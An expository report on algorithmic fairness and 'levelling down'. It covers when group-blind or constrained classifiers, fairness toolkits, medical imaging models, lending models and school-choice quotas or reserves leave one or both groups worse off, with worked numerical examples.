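A profile can have a low ζ because its holders are barely good enough to accept, or because nearly all of them belong to the advantaged group. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and c = 0.5. If people with one profile have an 80% chance of being qualified and 95% of them are in group 1, its ζ is 0.3 / 1.8, or about 0.17. If people with another profile have a 60% chance and 55% of them are in group 1, its ζ is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. People with the first profile lose their places first, including the 5% who are in group 0, even though they are more likely to be qualified than people with the second.

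Yang and colleagues identify two conditions under which both groups must move the same way. A denotes the values of ζ among profiles typical of group 1, and B denotes those among profiles typical of group 0.

| Condition | Meaning when group 1 is advantaged | Effect on both groups' rates |
|---|---|---|
| A_max ≤ B_min (deletion only) | Refusing the most expensive group-1-like profile costs no more than approving the cheapest group-0-like one | Fall or stay the same |
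| B_max < A_min (inclusion only) | Approving the most expensive group-0-like profile costs less than refusing the cheapest group-1-like one | Rise or stay the same |

In the deletion-only case, the designer closes the gap entirely through refusals, and masked members of group 0 are refused along with the group-1 members they resemble. The blind version of the lending example is such a case, because refusing H applicants cost the lender 4 for each percentage point of the gap in approval rates, while approving L applicants would have cost 7.5. In the inclusion-only case, the designer closes the gap entirely through new approvals, and masked members of group 1 are approved along with members of group 0. This levelling up can happen when a lender already approves nearly everyone and the few applicants it refuses score just below the cutoff and have profiles typical of group 0.

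Both conditions are demanding. A group-0-like profile that the rule already approves has a negative ζ, so the deletion-only condition can hold only if the unconstrained rule approves no such profile. Every approval then widens the gap or leaves it unchanged, so at ε = 0 the designer has to refuse everyone except people whose profile is equally common in both groups. Similarly, the inclusion-only condition requires the unconstrained rule to approve every group-1-like profile, and at ε = 0 the designer has to approve everyone, with the same exception.

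Most populations probably meet neither condition. New refusals and new approvals can then happen together, and a group's rate can be below its original level at one tolerance and above it at a tighter one. Both groups can still lose, as they did in the hiring example, which meets neither condition because the employer was already hiring people with trade certificates. To know whether a blind rule will hurt everyone, a designer has to calculate the rates for the population in question.

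Precision can also rise or fall under a blind rule. It rises in a group if the people refused were the least likely in that group to be qualified, and falls if they were the most likely. Unlike a group-aware rule, a blind rule can raise precision in both groups. In the hiring example, precision rises from 58% to 63% in group 1 and from 73% to 79% in group 0.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang and colleagues measure how well an algorithm treats a group by the group's average error, or more generally by the average harm from wrong decisions, instead of by its approval rate. One outcome beats another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome beats. Its shape depends on whether the inputs are group-balanced.

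The test for whether inputs are group-balanced or group-skewed uses the algorithm that is best for each group. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has the lower error under its own best algorithm. Suppose frequent changes of address are a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. An algorithm that treats this signal correctly for one group treats it incorrectly for the other, so the inputs are group-balanced. The inputs are group-skewed if one group's error is no higher than the other's even under the algorithm that is best for the other group. This can happen when hospitals keep more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones.

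With balanced inputs, the frontier contains only trade-offs between one group's accuracy and the other's. A proposal that raises both groups' errors to narrow the gap can't be optimal for anyone whose preferences respect the ordering above, however much they care about equality. With skewed inputs, the frontier can also include a stretch where both errors rise while the gap shrinks. The gap shrinks there because some people get a decision that is wrong for both groups but raises the better-served group's error more.

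In a small example from the paper, a yes-or-no score predicts the true outcome with an error of 1/4 in the Red group and 1/3 in the Blue group. Following the score is best for both groups, so the inputs are skewed towards Red. A group-blind designer who insists on closing the gap of 1/12 has to ignore the score, which raises both groups' errors to 1/2, the same as tossing a coin. The two errors rise by 5/12 in total, so a designer who gives each group's error a weight of 1 has to give the gap a weight of more than 5 before closing it is worthwhile.

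*Algorithm Design* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, calls such a loss of accuracy for both groups "justified" if and only if inputs are skewed. "Justified" here means only that some designer in the class would choose the loss. The class includes people who value a smaller gap for its own sake, but a designer who cared only about the worse-off group's error would never choose the loss. Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should choose it, though they cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects would accept less for everybody to get a more equal division.

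### When access to group identity helps

In the Red and Blue example, equality does much less harm when the rule can use group identity. The designer can follow the score for Blue and make deliberate mistakes for Red until both errors are 1/3. This raises Red's error but keeps Blue's as low as possible. To justify equality, the designer now has to give the gap a weight of just over 1, instead of 5. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that when group identity is an input, the worse-off group gets its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier, so equality harms only the better-off group.

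In another setting, a regulator controls the inputs while someone else, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the algorithm. For example, a hospital might want as many correct diagnoses as possible, while a health ministry also wants error rates to be similar across groups. If the remaining inputs are balanced, banning group identity makes every possible regulator worse off, because the hospital can no longer interpret the same signal differently for each group. If the inputs are skewed, some regulators lose nothing. In the Red and Blue example, a regulator who cared only about accuracy wouldn't mind the ban, since following the score is best for both groups anyway. One who cared mainly about the gap in error rates would end up with errors of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

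The regulator can bring the error rate to 1/3 for both groups by tampering with the data. It passes on Blue's scores unchanged and reverses one in six of Red's, which raises Red's error rate to 5/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 3/4 = 1/3. The algorithm never sees anyone's group, but the procedure as a whole uses group membership, so two people with the same true score can face different odds. A US employer could hardly do this with a hiring test, since federal law also forbids altering test results by race or sex.

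Whether the rule may use group membership also affects whether other inputs are worth keeping. In one of the paper's examples, both groups have an error rate of 50% without a test score. With the score, the rate falls to 0% for one group and 40% for the other. A regulator who cares only about the gap between these rates would ban the test if the rule couldn't use group membership. If it could, the regulator could instead add noise to the scores of the group with no errors, so that both groups have an error rate of 40%. Liang and colleagues conclude that banning affirmative action may give some universities a reason to drop admissions tests. Their model doesn't include a limit on places or unequal access to testing, so it shows a possible motive but doesn't predict what universities will do.

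Letting the rule use group identity may bring only modest benefits in practice. Liang and colleagues estimated the frontier for two sets of hospital data, one with 48,784 observations of Black and white patients and one with 101,766 observations of men and women with diabetes. The first was skewed, and on most of its frontier, narrowing the gap between the two groups' errors meant raising both. The second had almost no conflict between equality and accuracy. Allowing a separate algorithm for each group did little in either case for designers who cared only about total accuracy or only about the gap, but it helped those who cared about both.

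## What happens when the target is tightened in trained models

The limits for the best possible classifier assume perfect knowledge of each applicant's chances. In practice, organisations train a model on a limited sample, add a fairness constraint or penalty, and tighten it until the gap between groups looks small enough. This can leave both groups worse off, because of the target itself or because the training method damages the model.

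### Support vector machines

Hu and Chen studied tightening in the support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates people with a flat boundary. Each person gets a score β·x + b, where x lists the person's features and training sets the numbers β and b. People with positive scores get the favourable label. Training balances a wide margin on both sides of the boundary against a penalty for each person who falls inside the margin or on the wrong side.

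The fairness constraint is

|(1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(β·xᵢ + b)| ≤ ε

where n is the number of people, zᵢ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, and z̄ is the average of z. The left side is the covariance between group membership and score. It equals the difference between the groups' average scores multiplied by z̄(1 − z̄). For groups of equal size that factor is 0.25, so a tolerance of 0.045 lets the average scores differ by 0.18. Hu and Chen took this constraint from earlier work because a computer can solve the resulting problem exactly and efficiently, which is rarely true of a constraint on the labels themselves. The price is that ε limits the gap in favourable labels only indirectly.

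A group's welfare is again its selection rate, the share with the favourable label. Lowering ε moves the boundary smoothly, but a person's label changes only when the boundary passes them, so welfare changes in steps. To find these steps, Hu and Chen use the weight that training gives each person. The weight is zero for people the model classifies correctly and outside the margin, highest for people it misclassifies, and in between for people on the edge of the margin. As ε changes, each weight changes linearly between breakpoints, which are the values of ε where someone moves from one of these sets to another. According to Hu and Chen, nobody's label changes between breakpoints.

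This count is slightly rough because Hu and Chen treat everyone with the maximum weight as misclassified, and some of these people may be inside the margin but on the correct side of the boundary. Some labels may therefore change at values of ε other than Hu and Chen's breakpoints. Welfare would still change in steps, since a finite sample contains a limited number of people whose labels can change.

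At a typical breakpoint, one person changes sets. If that person loses the favourable label when the target is tightened, the tighter solution is Pareto-dominated, because one group is worse off, the other is unchanged, and the learner's loss is higher. When several such steps in a row affect both groups, the tighter solution leaves both groups and the learner worse off. Hu and Chen's theorem follows that a decision-maker who always prefers the outcome under the smaller ε violates the Pareto principle. One Pareto-dominated case is enough to prove this, because the theorem is about always preferring the smaller ε.

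The method was tested on the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with a prediction of high income treated as something like access to credit. The constraint has no effect when ε is above about 0.175, because the ordinary classifier already meets it. As ε falls from there and the constraint tightens, women generally gain favourable labels and men lose them, but the trend isn't steady. Lowering ε from about 0.045 to about 0.015 leaves both women and men worse off.

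That is a local reversal and not the overall trend. The invented percentages below have the same pattern.

| Tolerance ε | Women with the favourable label | Men with the favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.045 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.015 | 17% | 24% |

Going from the second row to the third hurts both groups, so a designer should stop at 0.045. But women are still far better off in the third row than in the first, so the reversal is no reason to drop the constraint. The gap in labels is 7 points in both of the lower rows even though ε has fallen, which can happen because ε limits the gap in scores rather than in labels. A designer can find such reversals with little computation. There are usually about as many breakpoints as people in the data, and computing both groups' welfare for every ε takes about as long as training a single support vector machine.

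### Why training methods take the cheap route

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why methods that seek both accuracy and equality tend to lower somebody's results. An equality target requires a common rate but doesn't specify what it should be, so the method sets it to preserve accuracy. Accuracy falls least when the method changes the labels of the people the model is least certain about.

In the lung cancer example, the designers closed the remaining recall gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. To see why, suppose both groups have the same number of cancer patients, the Black patients still labelled low risk have a 20% chance of cancer, and some white patients labelled high risk have a 52% chance.

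- Relabelling five of these Black patients as high risk catches one more cancer on average and adds four false alarms, which makes three more errors.
- Relabelling two of these white patients as low risk misses 1.04 more cancers on average and avoids 0.96 false alarms, which makes only 0.08 more errors.

Both changes narrow the recall gap by about the same amount. A method that maximises accuracy will select the second, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary scan as equally bad, although few doctors would agree that they are. The problem comes from combining an equality target with accuracy as the only other goal, and a designer who gave missed cancers more weight would get a different result.

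Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness toolkit, on the Adult data three times, each with a different equality target. Each time, the software raised the rate of the group with the lower rate and lowered the other group's. A method in IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, had a similar effect. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this levelling down, but by this report's narrower definition it is a trade-off between groups, because the disadvantaged group gained on the chosen measure.

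Losses for every group need a further explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe two situations in which an equality target may not help anyone. In one, the model cannot tell the groups apart well enough to treat their uncertain cases differently. In the other, developers never measure error rates on data the model was not trained on, so they can't tell a fairer model from a broken one.

### Face images

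The second situation is common in computer vision. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that a large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly. Its error on those images is then close to zero for every group, so a constraint that requires equal error rates on the training data is already satisfied.

They split a group's error on new data into three parts: noise in the labels (N), the model's systematic inability to fit the data (B, for bias), and the extra error from having learned on one particular sample (V, for variance). The gap between groups A and B is

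|N_A + B_A + V_A − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

For a small model, the gap in error between groups comes mostly from noise and bias. Both affect errors on the training data, so equalising those errors also tends to equalise errors on new data. For a large network trained on images with a single label each, noise and bias nearly vanish, and the gap is roughly the difference in variance, |V_A − V_B|. A constraint on the training data gives no information about that difference.

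The measured gap can still shrink, because damaging a model also narrows it. If a classifier is right for 95% of one group and 90% of another, replacing one decision in five with a coin toss lowers the accuracies to 86% and 82%, and the gap falls from 5 points to 4. Replacing every decision this way would bring both accuracies to 50% and close the gap.

Zietlow and colleagues tested whether published methods do something like this by running seven of them on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". One group was the people whom annotators had marked as male, and the other was everyone else. The table gives each method's change from its own baseline, in percentage points averaged over 13 labels.

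| Method | Accuracy, better group | Accuracy, worse group | Recall, better group | Recall, worse group | Recall gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −0.3 | −0.5 | −4.9 | +2.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 0.0 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −2.0 | 15.2 → 15.1 |
| Domain-independent training | −0.6 | −0.6 | +3.3 | +9.0 | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial training | −0.5 | −1.4 | −12.7 | −16.4 | 15.2 → 18.9 |
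| Debiasing with generated images | −0.4 | −0.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 | 12.5 → 9.1 |
| Penalty on the recall gap | 0.0 | −2.3 | −17.8 | −9.0 | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | −3.4 | −5.1 | −33.0 | −28.7 | 8.0 → 3.6 |

Accuracy for the worse group fell under all seven methods. Six of the seven narrowed the recall gap or left it almost unchanged, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have counted most of them as successes. The penalty, which is the most direct version of a strict equality target, removed more than two-thirds of the recall gap, but recall fell for both groups.

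The results are less uniform than the paper's main claim that existing methods degrade every group, and the best-performing groups most. Domain-independent training raised recall in both groups, and reweighting raised it in the worse one. The worse group also lost more accuracy than the better group under five of the methods, so the gap in accuracy widened while the gap in recall usually narrowed. In the averages, "better" and "worse" refer to whichever group scored higher or lower on each label, and the two can swap places, so a fall in both columns doesn't quite prove that men and women each lost on every label.

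Since the problem comes from poor generalisation, Zietlow and colleagues tried to improve generalisation. They used an image-generating neural network to blend each face with similar ones, and added the blends to the training data. This raised the worse group's accuracy by 0.2 points, and no other method they tested raised it at all. But the recall gap widened, and the worse group's recall fell by 1.6 to 3 points, depending on the version of the method.

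The benefit was much larger when they divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute in question. With 160,000 training images, generating extra images for whichever group was doing worst raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, but the gain went to the people who most needed it. Adding blended images without targeting the worst group left its accuracy at 61.8%. More of the same data didn't help either, since an ordinary model trained on only 10,000 images had already reached 62.2% for the worst group.

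### Chest X-rays

Medical imaging has the same problem, with higher stakes. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud et al., 2022) compared how nine methods performed for patients grouped by ethnicity, sex and age, using two large collections of hospital X-rays. The models detected fractures, collapsed lungs, or the absence of any finding. One of the main measures was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

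Equalised odds requires equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups. Three of the methods that aim for it add a penalty to training, with a weight chosen by the developer. At zero weight, all three are the same as ordinary training on data with equal numbers from each group. Zhang and colleagues gradually raised the weight and recorded the results for each ethnic group. At high weights, the gaps in recall and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly clears) fell to zero, but AUROC dropped sharply for every group and the predicted probabilities became less reliable. No increase in the weight gave any group a better model, because where recall rose, specificity fell to match.

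A developer who pays attention to the worst-off group would not pick these equalised models. When Zhang and colleagues chose the weight that gave the worst-off group its highest AUROC, they ended up with low weights, and the gaps between groups remained. However, aiming at the worst-off group didn't improve its results much. Three methods designed to help that group did no better than balancing the data.

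Another difficulty is that software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, sometimes incorrectly. When a radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the software had labelled "no finding", only 64.1% of the labels were correct. These labels were least accurate for patients over 80 and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. The models also performed worst on the oldest patients, so part of the measured gap may come from bad labels. Forcing equal error rates on such data would partly equalise how often the models match labels from faulty software, which does little for patients.

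### Loans that lower credit scores

In these imaging studies, the model itself gets worse. In a lending experiment in *Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023), the software works properly, but the disadvantaged group still ends up worse off.

Jorgensen and colleagues generated 100,000 loan applicants from real US credit score distributions, 12% of them Black and 88% white. They trained four types of model, first without a constraint and then under each of five fairness constraints: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, equal false positive rates and equal overall error rates. The models used only each applicant's credit score and race. The researchers measured benefit by the change in credit score. A borrower who repaid gained 75 points, a borrower who defaulted lost 150, and a rejected applicant's score stayed the same.

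The constraints narrowed the gaps they targeted. For decision trees, demographic parity cut the gap in approval rates from 49.4 percentage points to 0.45, while accuracy fell from 88.2% to 84.7%. Yet four of the five constraints left Black applicants with a worse average change in credit score than no constraint did, and demographic parity was the worst. The fifth, equal overall error rates, left them about as well off as no constraint did. Results for white applicants hardly changed under any constraint.

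These point values explain much of the result. A borrower breaks even on average when the chance of repayment is 150 / (75 + 150), or two-thirds. A model trained for accuracy approves anyone whose chance of repayment is above 50%. Lowering the cutoff for Black applicants below 50% adds borrowers whose expected loss is at least 37.5 points each.

The difference between the groups also fits the formula for the best group-aware rule, which divides the correction to each group's cutoff by the group's share of the population. When 12% of applicants are Black and 88% are white, demographic parity moves the cutoff for Black applicants about seven times as far as the cutoff for white applicants. When Jorgensen and colleagues built artificial datasets in which 88% of applicants were Black, the constrained models' results for Black applicants came close to those of the unconstrained model, as expected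 from the formula.

They also varied the point values at random around different averages. With an average gain and loss of 100 points each, the same four constraints still did worse than no constraint, but only demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants below its starting level. When the gain from repaying was larger than the loss from defaulting, the constraints differed less, although demographic parity remained the worst. These results leave out what the borrowers did with the money and how refusal harmed the people turned away, so the constraints might do better under a full measure of utility.

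### Newer methods

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 still find the effect, though not for every method. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on X-rays covering 15 findings. Some were "neutralisers", which alter an image to hide attributes such as the patient's age or sex. With no mitigation, the worst-off age group had a median AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.731, and the gap to the best-off group was 0.052. The strategies didn't differ significantly in how evenly they served the groups (p = 0.32), but they did differ in how well they served the worst-off group. The older kind of neutraliser came last on that measure, lowering the group's performance without a detectable gain in equality. The newer neutraliser did about as well for that group as the original model.

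Tomar's 2025 results, in which every group lost accuracy, are another recent case. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested six ways of adjusting the output of a system that flags at-risk college students, and recorded the flag rate, recall and false positive rate separately for students under 25, from 25 to 35, and over 35. The methods had uneven effects, and the paper distinguishes results that fell below the original model's from corrections that widened the gap for a group already behind. It also limits flags to between 8% and 25% of students, the range the college's advisers can handle, so a method that helps a group by flagging many more people isn't usable.

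*MultiFair* (2025) describes a method for training medical models on several kinds of data at once, which adjusts how much each kind of data and each group influences learning. On three datasets, the method narrowed the gaps between groups without lowering overall diagnostic performance, and the improvement held over repeated runs. Because overall performance did not fall, it is unlikely that every group did worse, but one of them still could have. The result does suggest that training can narrow gaps without making the model worse overall.

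### Which losses come from the definition

Some of these losses would remain with unlimited data and perfect training. Demographic parity is the clearest case, because even an institution that knows exactly who is qualified may have to make mistakes on purpose to meet it, as in the model of Mouzannar and colleagues. The harm in Jorgensen and colleagues' experiment is probably of this kind, since their models used just two features and had 70,000 training examples.

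Definitions that compare error rates are different, because a perfect classifier satisfies them. One of these, equal opportunity, requires equal recall across groups. In the FairMixup experiment on face images, the baseline model had a recall of 80.9% for the better group and 72.9% for the worse one. A developer who may use group membership could satisfy equal opportunity exactly by withdrawing about one in ten of the better group's positive predictions at random, lowering that group's recall to 72.9% and leaving the worse group's unchanged. FairMixup ended with 47.9% and 44.3%, and still had a gap. Equal opportunity did not require the worse group to lose almost 29 points, so nearly all of that loss must come from the training method or from a ban on using group membership.

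The calculation doesn't fully apply to equalised odds, because that target fixes two rates. A method that gives each group its own cutoff must find one pair of recall and false positive rate that every group can reach. As Tomar explains, the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits all the others. The shared pair may also make both groups' results less accurate, because it is a compromise between the strict model that is most accurate where few people have the condition and the lenient one that is most accurate where many do. That probably accounts for part of the 13-point loss that Tomar found on US census data.

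Hu and Chen's reversal comes from the constraint itself, applied to a single boundary for both groups, and perhaps from the use of scores in place of labels. Their method finds the exact solution at every ε, so poor optimisation isn't the cause. Nor is a failure to generalise, because they count the labels of the same people they trained the model on.

Chance can also make a group appear to gain or lose. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined attempts to improve a language model's results for the worst-off group by rewording its instructions. Developers try many wordings and keep the one with the best result for the lowest-scoring group, which tends to exaggerate the gain. In one test, on online comments, the apparent gain was no larger than chance could produce. In another, on toxic language in several languages, the model improved on Amharic, but a different language then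 had the lowest score, so looking only at the lowest score hid the improvement. None of four gains for particular groups carried over to other models given the same wording. A developer who sees both groups drop slightly between two values of ε should repeat the comparison on new data and report each group's results separately before blaming the fairness target.

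## Hard quotas and reserved seats in school admissions

A lender can decide on each applicant separately, but a school place given to one child isn't available to another. A rule that moves one student can displace others in turn, and may leave a student it was meant to help worse off. This can happen without prediction errors or badly trained models.

Many school systems assign places centrally. Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in school choice*, cite a finding that 60% of countries with more than two million residents use at least one such system. Each family ranks the schools, and each school has a priority order over students, based for example on test scores or distance from home. One of the most common procedures is deferred acceptance:

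1. Every student applies to their first choice.
2. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next school on their list. The schools compare the new applicants with those they are holding, keep the ones with the highest priority and reject the others.
4. Step 3 repeats until no school rejects anyone, and the places then become final.

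Deferred acceptance produces a stable assignment, meaning that no student is in a school they would rather refuse and that any school a student prefers to their own is full of students with higher priority. Of all stable assignments, it finds the one that is best for every student, and no family can gain by misreporting its preferences.

### How a cap can hurt the students it is for

Some districts set quotas for different types of student. Jefferson County, Kentucky, for example, requires elementary schools to give between 15% and 50% of their seats to students from the area where the intended beneficiaries of affirmative action are most concentrated, according to *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025). The simplest quota caps the number of majority students in a school.

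Suppose school 1 has two seats and school 2 has one. Both schools rank majority student M1 first, majority student M2 second and minority student m third. M1 and M2 prefer school 1, and m prefers school 2. With no quota, all three get their first choice. The district now allows school 1 only one majority student.

- M1 and M2 apply to school 1, which holds M1 and rejects M2.
- M2 applies to school 2, which is holding m. M2 has higher priority, so school 2 rejects m.
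- m applies to school 1 and gets the seat that M2 could not have.

School 1 now has the mix of students that the district wanted, but M2 and m are in their second-choice schools, and M1 is in the same school as before. The minority group is worse off, and the majority group is worse off on average, which makes this strong levelling down.

The example comes from *School choice* (Kojima, 2012), which proves that in some markets affirmative action hurts every minority student under any stable procedure. This doesn't mean that quotas usually hurt minority students. *Axiomatic Affirmative Action Design in School Choice* (Pápai, 2023) states the result using a condition called minimal responsiveness, which requires that if a stronger policy changes minority students' places at all, at least one of them is better off. No stable procedure meets this condition in every market, whether the policy uses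 quotas or raises minority students' priority, as bonus points on an exam do.

In the example, only one assignment is stable under the cap, so every stable procedure produces it. Giving up stability wouldn't save m's seat either, unless some student goes without a school. There are three seats for three students, one majority student has to leave school 1, and the only seat outside school 1 is m's.

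Kojima found the same flaw in top trading cycles, a procedure in which students in effect trade the seats they have priority for. The procedure leaves no further exchange that would help some students without hurting others, but it isn't stable in the sense above.

### Reserving seats instead

Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013), in *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, proposed replacing caps with reserves. A school with a reserve gives minority applicants first claim on a set number of seats, but majority students may take any that no minority applicant wants. The corresponding reserve is the school's number of seats minus its cap, so a cap of one at school 1, which has two seats, becomes a reserve of one.

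With that reserve, M1 and M2 apply to school 1 as before. No minority student has applied there, so the school holds both. School 2 holds m. Nobody is rejected, so all three students get their first choice. If m had preferred school 1, the reserve would have given her a seat there.

Hafalir and colleagues proved that deferred acceptance with reserves gives every student a place at least as good as deferred acceptance with the corresponding caps does, so the result with caps is Pareto-dominated whenever the two differ. The proof starts from any assignment that is stable under the caps. If it isn't also stable under the reserves, some majority student must want a seat that a cap leaves empty. The school can fill that seat, another school can fill the seat this student leaves, and so on. Each move helps a student without hurting any other, and the moves end in an assignment that is stable under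 the reserves. Deferred acceptance with reserves does at least as well for every student, because it finds the best stable assignment for students.

A second theorem shows that at least one minority student must do at least as well under reserves as with no policy, so reserves can't hurt every minority student as a cap can. If reserves hurt them all, the minority students could each claim that the only school they would accept was the one they would have attended without the policy. They would all get those places and gain from the lie, which is impossible because no group of students can lie in a way that benefits all its members.

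Reserves may also have practical advantages. *Affirmative Action through Minority Reserves* (Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which reserves made participants more likely to report their preferences truthfully. Sirguiado and Xie show that when students see their own places and those of some minority students, reserves can also make it harder for officials to favour particular students undetected. If everyone can see the full list of places, officials can't cheat undetected under either policy.

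### When reserves backfire

The second theorem protects only one minority student, and Hafalir and colleagues give an example in which a reserve helps nobody. Schools A, B and C have one seat each, and all rank the students in the order 1, 2, 3. Student 1 belongs to the majority, and students 2 and 3 belong to the minority.

| Student | Preferences | No reserve | Seat in A reserved | All seats reserved |
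|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority) | A, C, B | A | C | B |
| 2 (minority) | C, A, B | C | A | C |
| 3 (minority) | A, B, C | B | B | A |

If only A's seat is reserved, student 3 takes it from student 1, who then takes C's seat from student 2. Student 2 then takes A's seat from student 3, who ends up in B, as she would have without the reserve. Students 1 and 2 have both dropped from their first choice to their second, so both groups are worse off on average. Because A has only one seat, reserving it is the same as ranking every minority student above every majority student there, so bonus points can backfire in the same way.

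One solution is for every school to reserve at least as many seats as the number of minority students it would admit without any policy. No minority student can then end up worse off than with no policy. Without a policy, A admits no minority students and B and C admit one each, so the last column meets this condition. Student 3 gets her first choice, student 2 keeps hers, and student 1 drops to his third, so the majority student is now the one worse off. Hafalir and colleagues suggest estimating the numbers from past admissions, since families might manipulate a trial run that used their real applications.

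Dogan (2016), in *Responsive affirmative action in school choice*, calls the problem "pervasive" and traces it to students like student 3, whose minority status doesn't help them but can hurt other minority students. Dogan's rule treats such students as majority students. In the example, A would then keep student 1, and everyone would get the same place as without a reserve. The rule never hurts a minority student without benefiting another.

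Kitahara and Okumura (2026), in *School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments*, get a similar guarantee by relaxing stability. Their procedure ignores a student's complaint about losing a seat to another student unless the first student has higher priority under both the original and the adjusted orders. Student 3 could complain that student 1 has the seat in A, but student 3 ranks above student 1 only in the adjusted order. The procedure therefore also leaves all three students where they were, so the policy harms no one but achieves nothing in this market.

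A reserve can also fail because of the order in which a school fills its seats. Boston set aside half of the seats at its schools for children living within walking distance, but this gave those children almost no advantage. Che and colleagues explain that the district filled the reserved seats first, so those seats went to the local children with the best lottery numbers. The remaining local children, who had worse numbers, did badly in the competition for the open seats.

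Suppose a school has four seats, two of them reserved for local children, and the lottery order is local, outside, local, outside, local. If the school fills the reserved seats first, the first two local children take them and the two outside children get the open seats. The school then admits two local children, the same number as with no reserve. If the school fills the open seats first, they go to one local and one outside child, and the other two local children get the reserved seats, so the school admits three local children.

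### Hard and soft bounds

Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues (2014), in *School choice with controlled choice constraints*, extended the comparison to several types of student, each with a minimum and a maximum number of seats per school. A hard bound is a limit that every assignment must meet. A soft bound only changes priorities. A school favours types below their minimum and disfavours types above their maximum, but it can still fall short of a minimum or exceed a maximum.

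With hard bounds, there may be no assignment that is both fair and free of waste. In an invented example, schools X, Y and Z have one seat each, and X must enrol at least one student from a protected group. The only students, Ana and Ben, both belong to it. Ana prefers Y, then Z, then X, and Ben prefers Z, then Y, then X. Ben has priority at Y, and Ana has priority at Z.

Either Ana or Ben has to go to X to meet its minimum. If Ana goes to X and Ben goes to Z, the result is unfair to Ana, because she wants the seat at Z and has priority there. If Ana goes to X and Ben goes to Y, the result is wasteful, because Ben would rather have the empty seat at Z. Sending Ben to X creates the same two problems with the roles reversed. With a soft bound, Ana goes to Y and Ben goes to Z, so both get their first choice, but X misses its minimum.

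Soft bounds always allow a fair assignment that wastes no seats, but a district may still have to choose between students' preferences and its diversity targets. According to Che and colleagues' summary of the results, deferred acceptance gives students the best such assignment when students apply to schools, and comes closest to the targets when schools make the offers.

The difference matters in Kojima's example. If the schools make the offers, school 1 first offers its reserved seat to m and its other seat to M1. School 2 also offers its seat to M1. M1 prefers school 1 and declines, so school 2 offers the seat to M2, who accepts. M2 and m end up in their second-choice schools, as they did under the cap. To protect m, the district needs both a reserve and a procedure in which students apply.

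Soft bounds may also become hard in practice. Hafalir and colleagues cite the economist Roland Fryer's argument that goals turn into quotas when auditors can't see how an organisation makes its decisions. They reply that a central school system can show an auditor every preference and priority. An employer usually can't do that, so the case for soft targets is probably weaker in hiring.

### How often quotas backfire

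Hafalir and colleagues simulated a district with 1,000 students, 20% of them from the minority, and 20 schools of 50 seats. In the main runs, each school could take at most 40 majority students. That leaves exactly 800 places for 800 majority students, so everyone can have a place only if every school is exactly 20% minority. The cap is effectively a strict equality target. If one school admits an eleventh minority student, at least one majority student has no place while a seat elsewhere stays empty.

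The harm was greatest when families disagreed about which schools were best and schools ranked students very differently. In the median run under those conditions, about 20% of minority students were worse off under the caps than with no policy. When preferences and priorities were completely uncorrelated, replacing the caps with reserves gave 27% of minority students and 52% of majority students better places. Compared with no policy, reserves helped, on average, about 50 times as many minority students as they hurt.

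These figures show that quotas often hurt individual minority students, but they don't show that quotas hurt the group on average. The quotas helped between 5% and 40% of minority students, depending on the settings, and the simulations counted how many students moved up or down without measuring how much they gained or lost. The advantage of reserves also shrank when minority students had lower priority on average, which is a common reason for having such a policy. If all students rank schools the same way and all schools rank students the same way, quotas and reserves give minority students identical places, and neither policy hurts any of them.

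Caps of 40 and 42 majority students per school caused harm, but at 46 or more, neither caps nor reserves had much effect. Liu (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, proves that under deferred acceptance, caps and reserves lead to the same assignment if competition for seats is strong enough or the number of schools is large enough. However, *On the Asymptotic Performance of Affirmative Actions in School Choice* (2022) shows that under top trading cycles, the two policies can still give different results in large markets.

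Evidence from real school systems is thinner. Escobar and Huerta (2024) used Chilean data to study the trade-offs of using reserved seats to reduce school segregation. *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India* (2026) cites work by Ríos and colleagues finding that flexible quotas can also create inefficiencies in centralised college admissions.

Quotas have also left seats empty. Hafalir and colleagues mention a parent in Louisville, Kentucky, who sued a school district because a racial quota kept a child out of a school with plenty of room. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-based school admissions in 2007, and districts began to use other measures of diversity.

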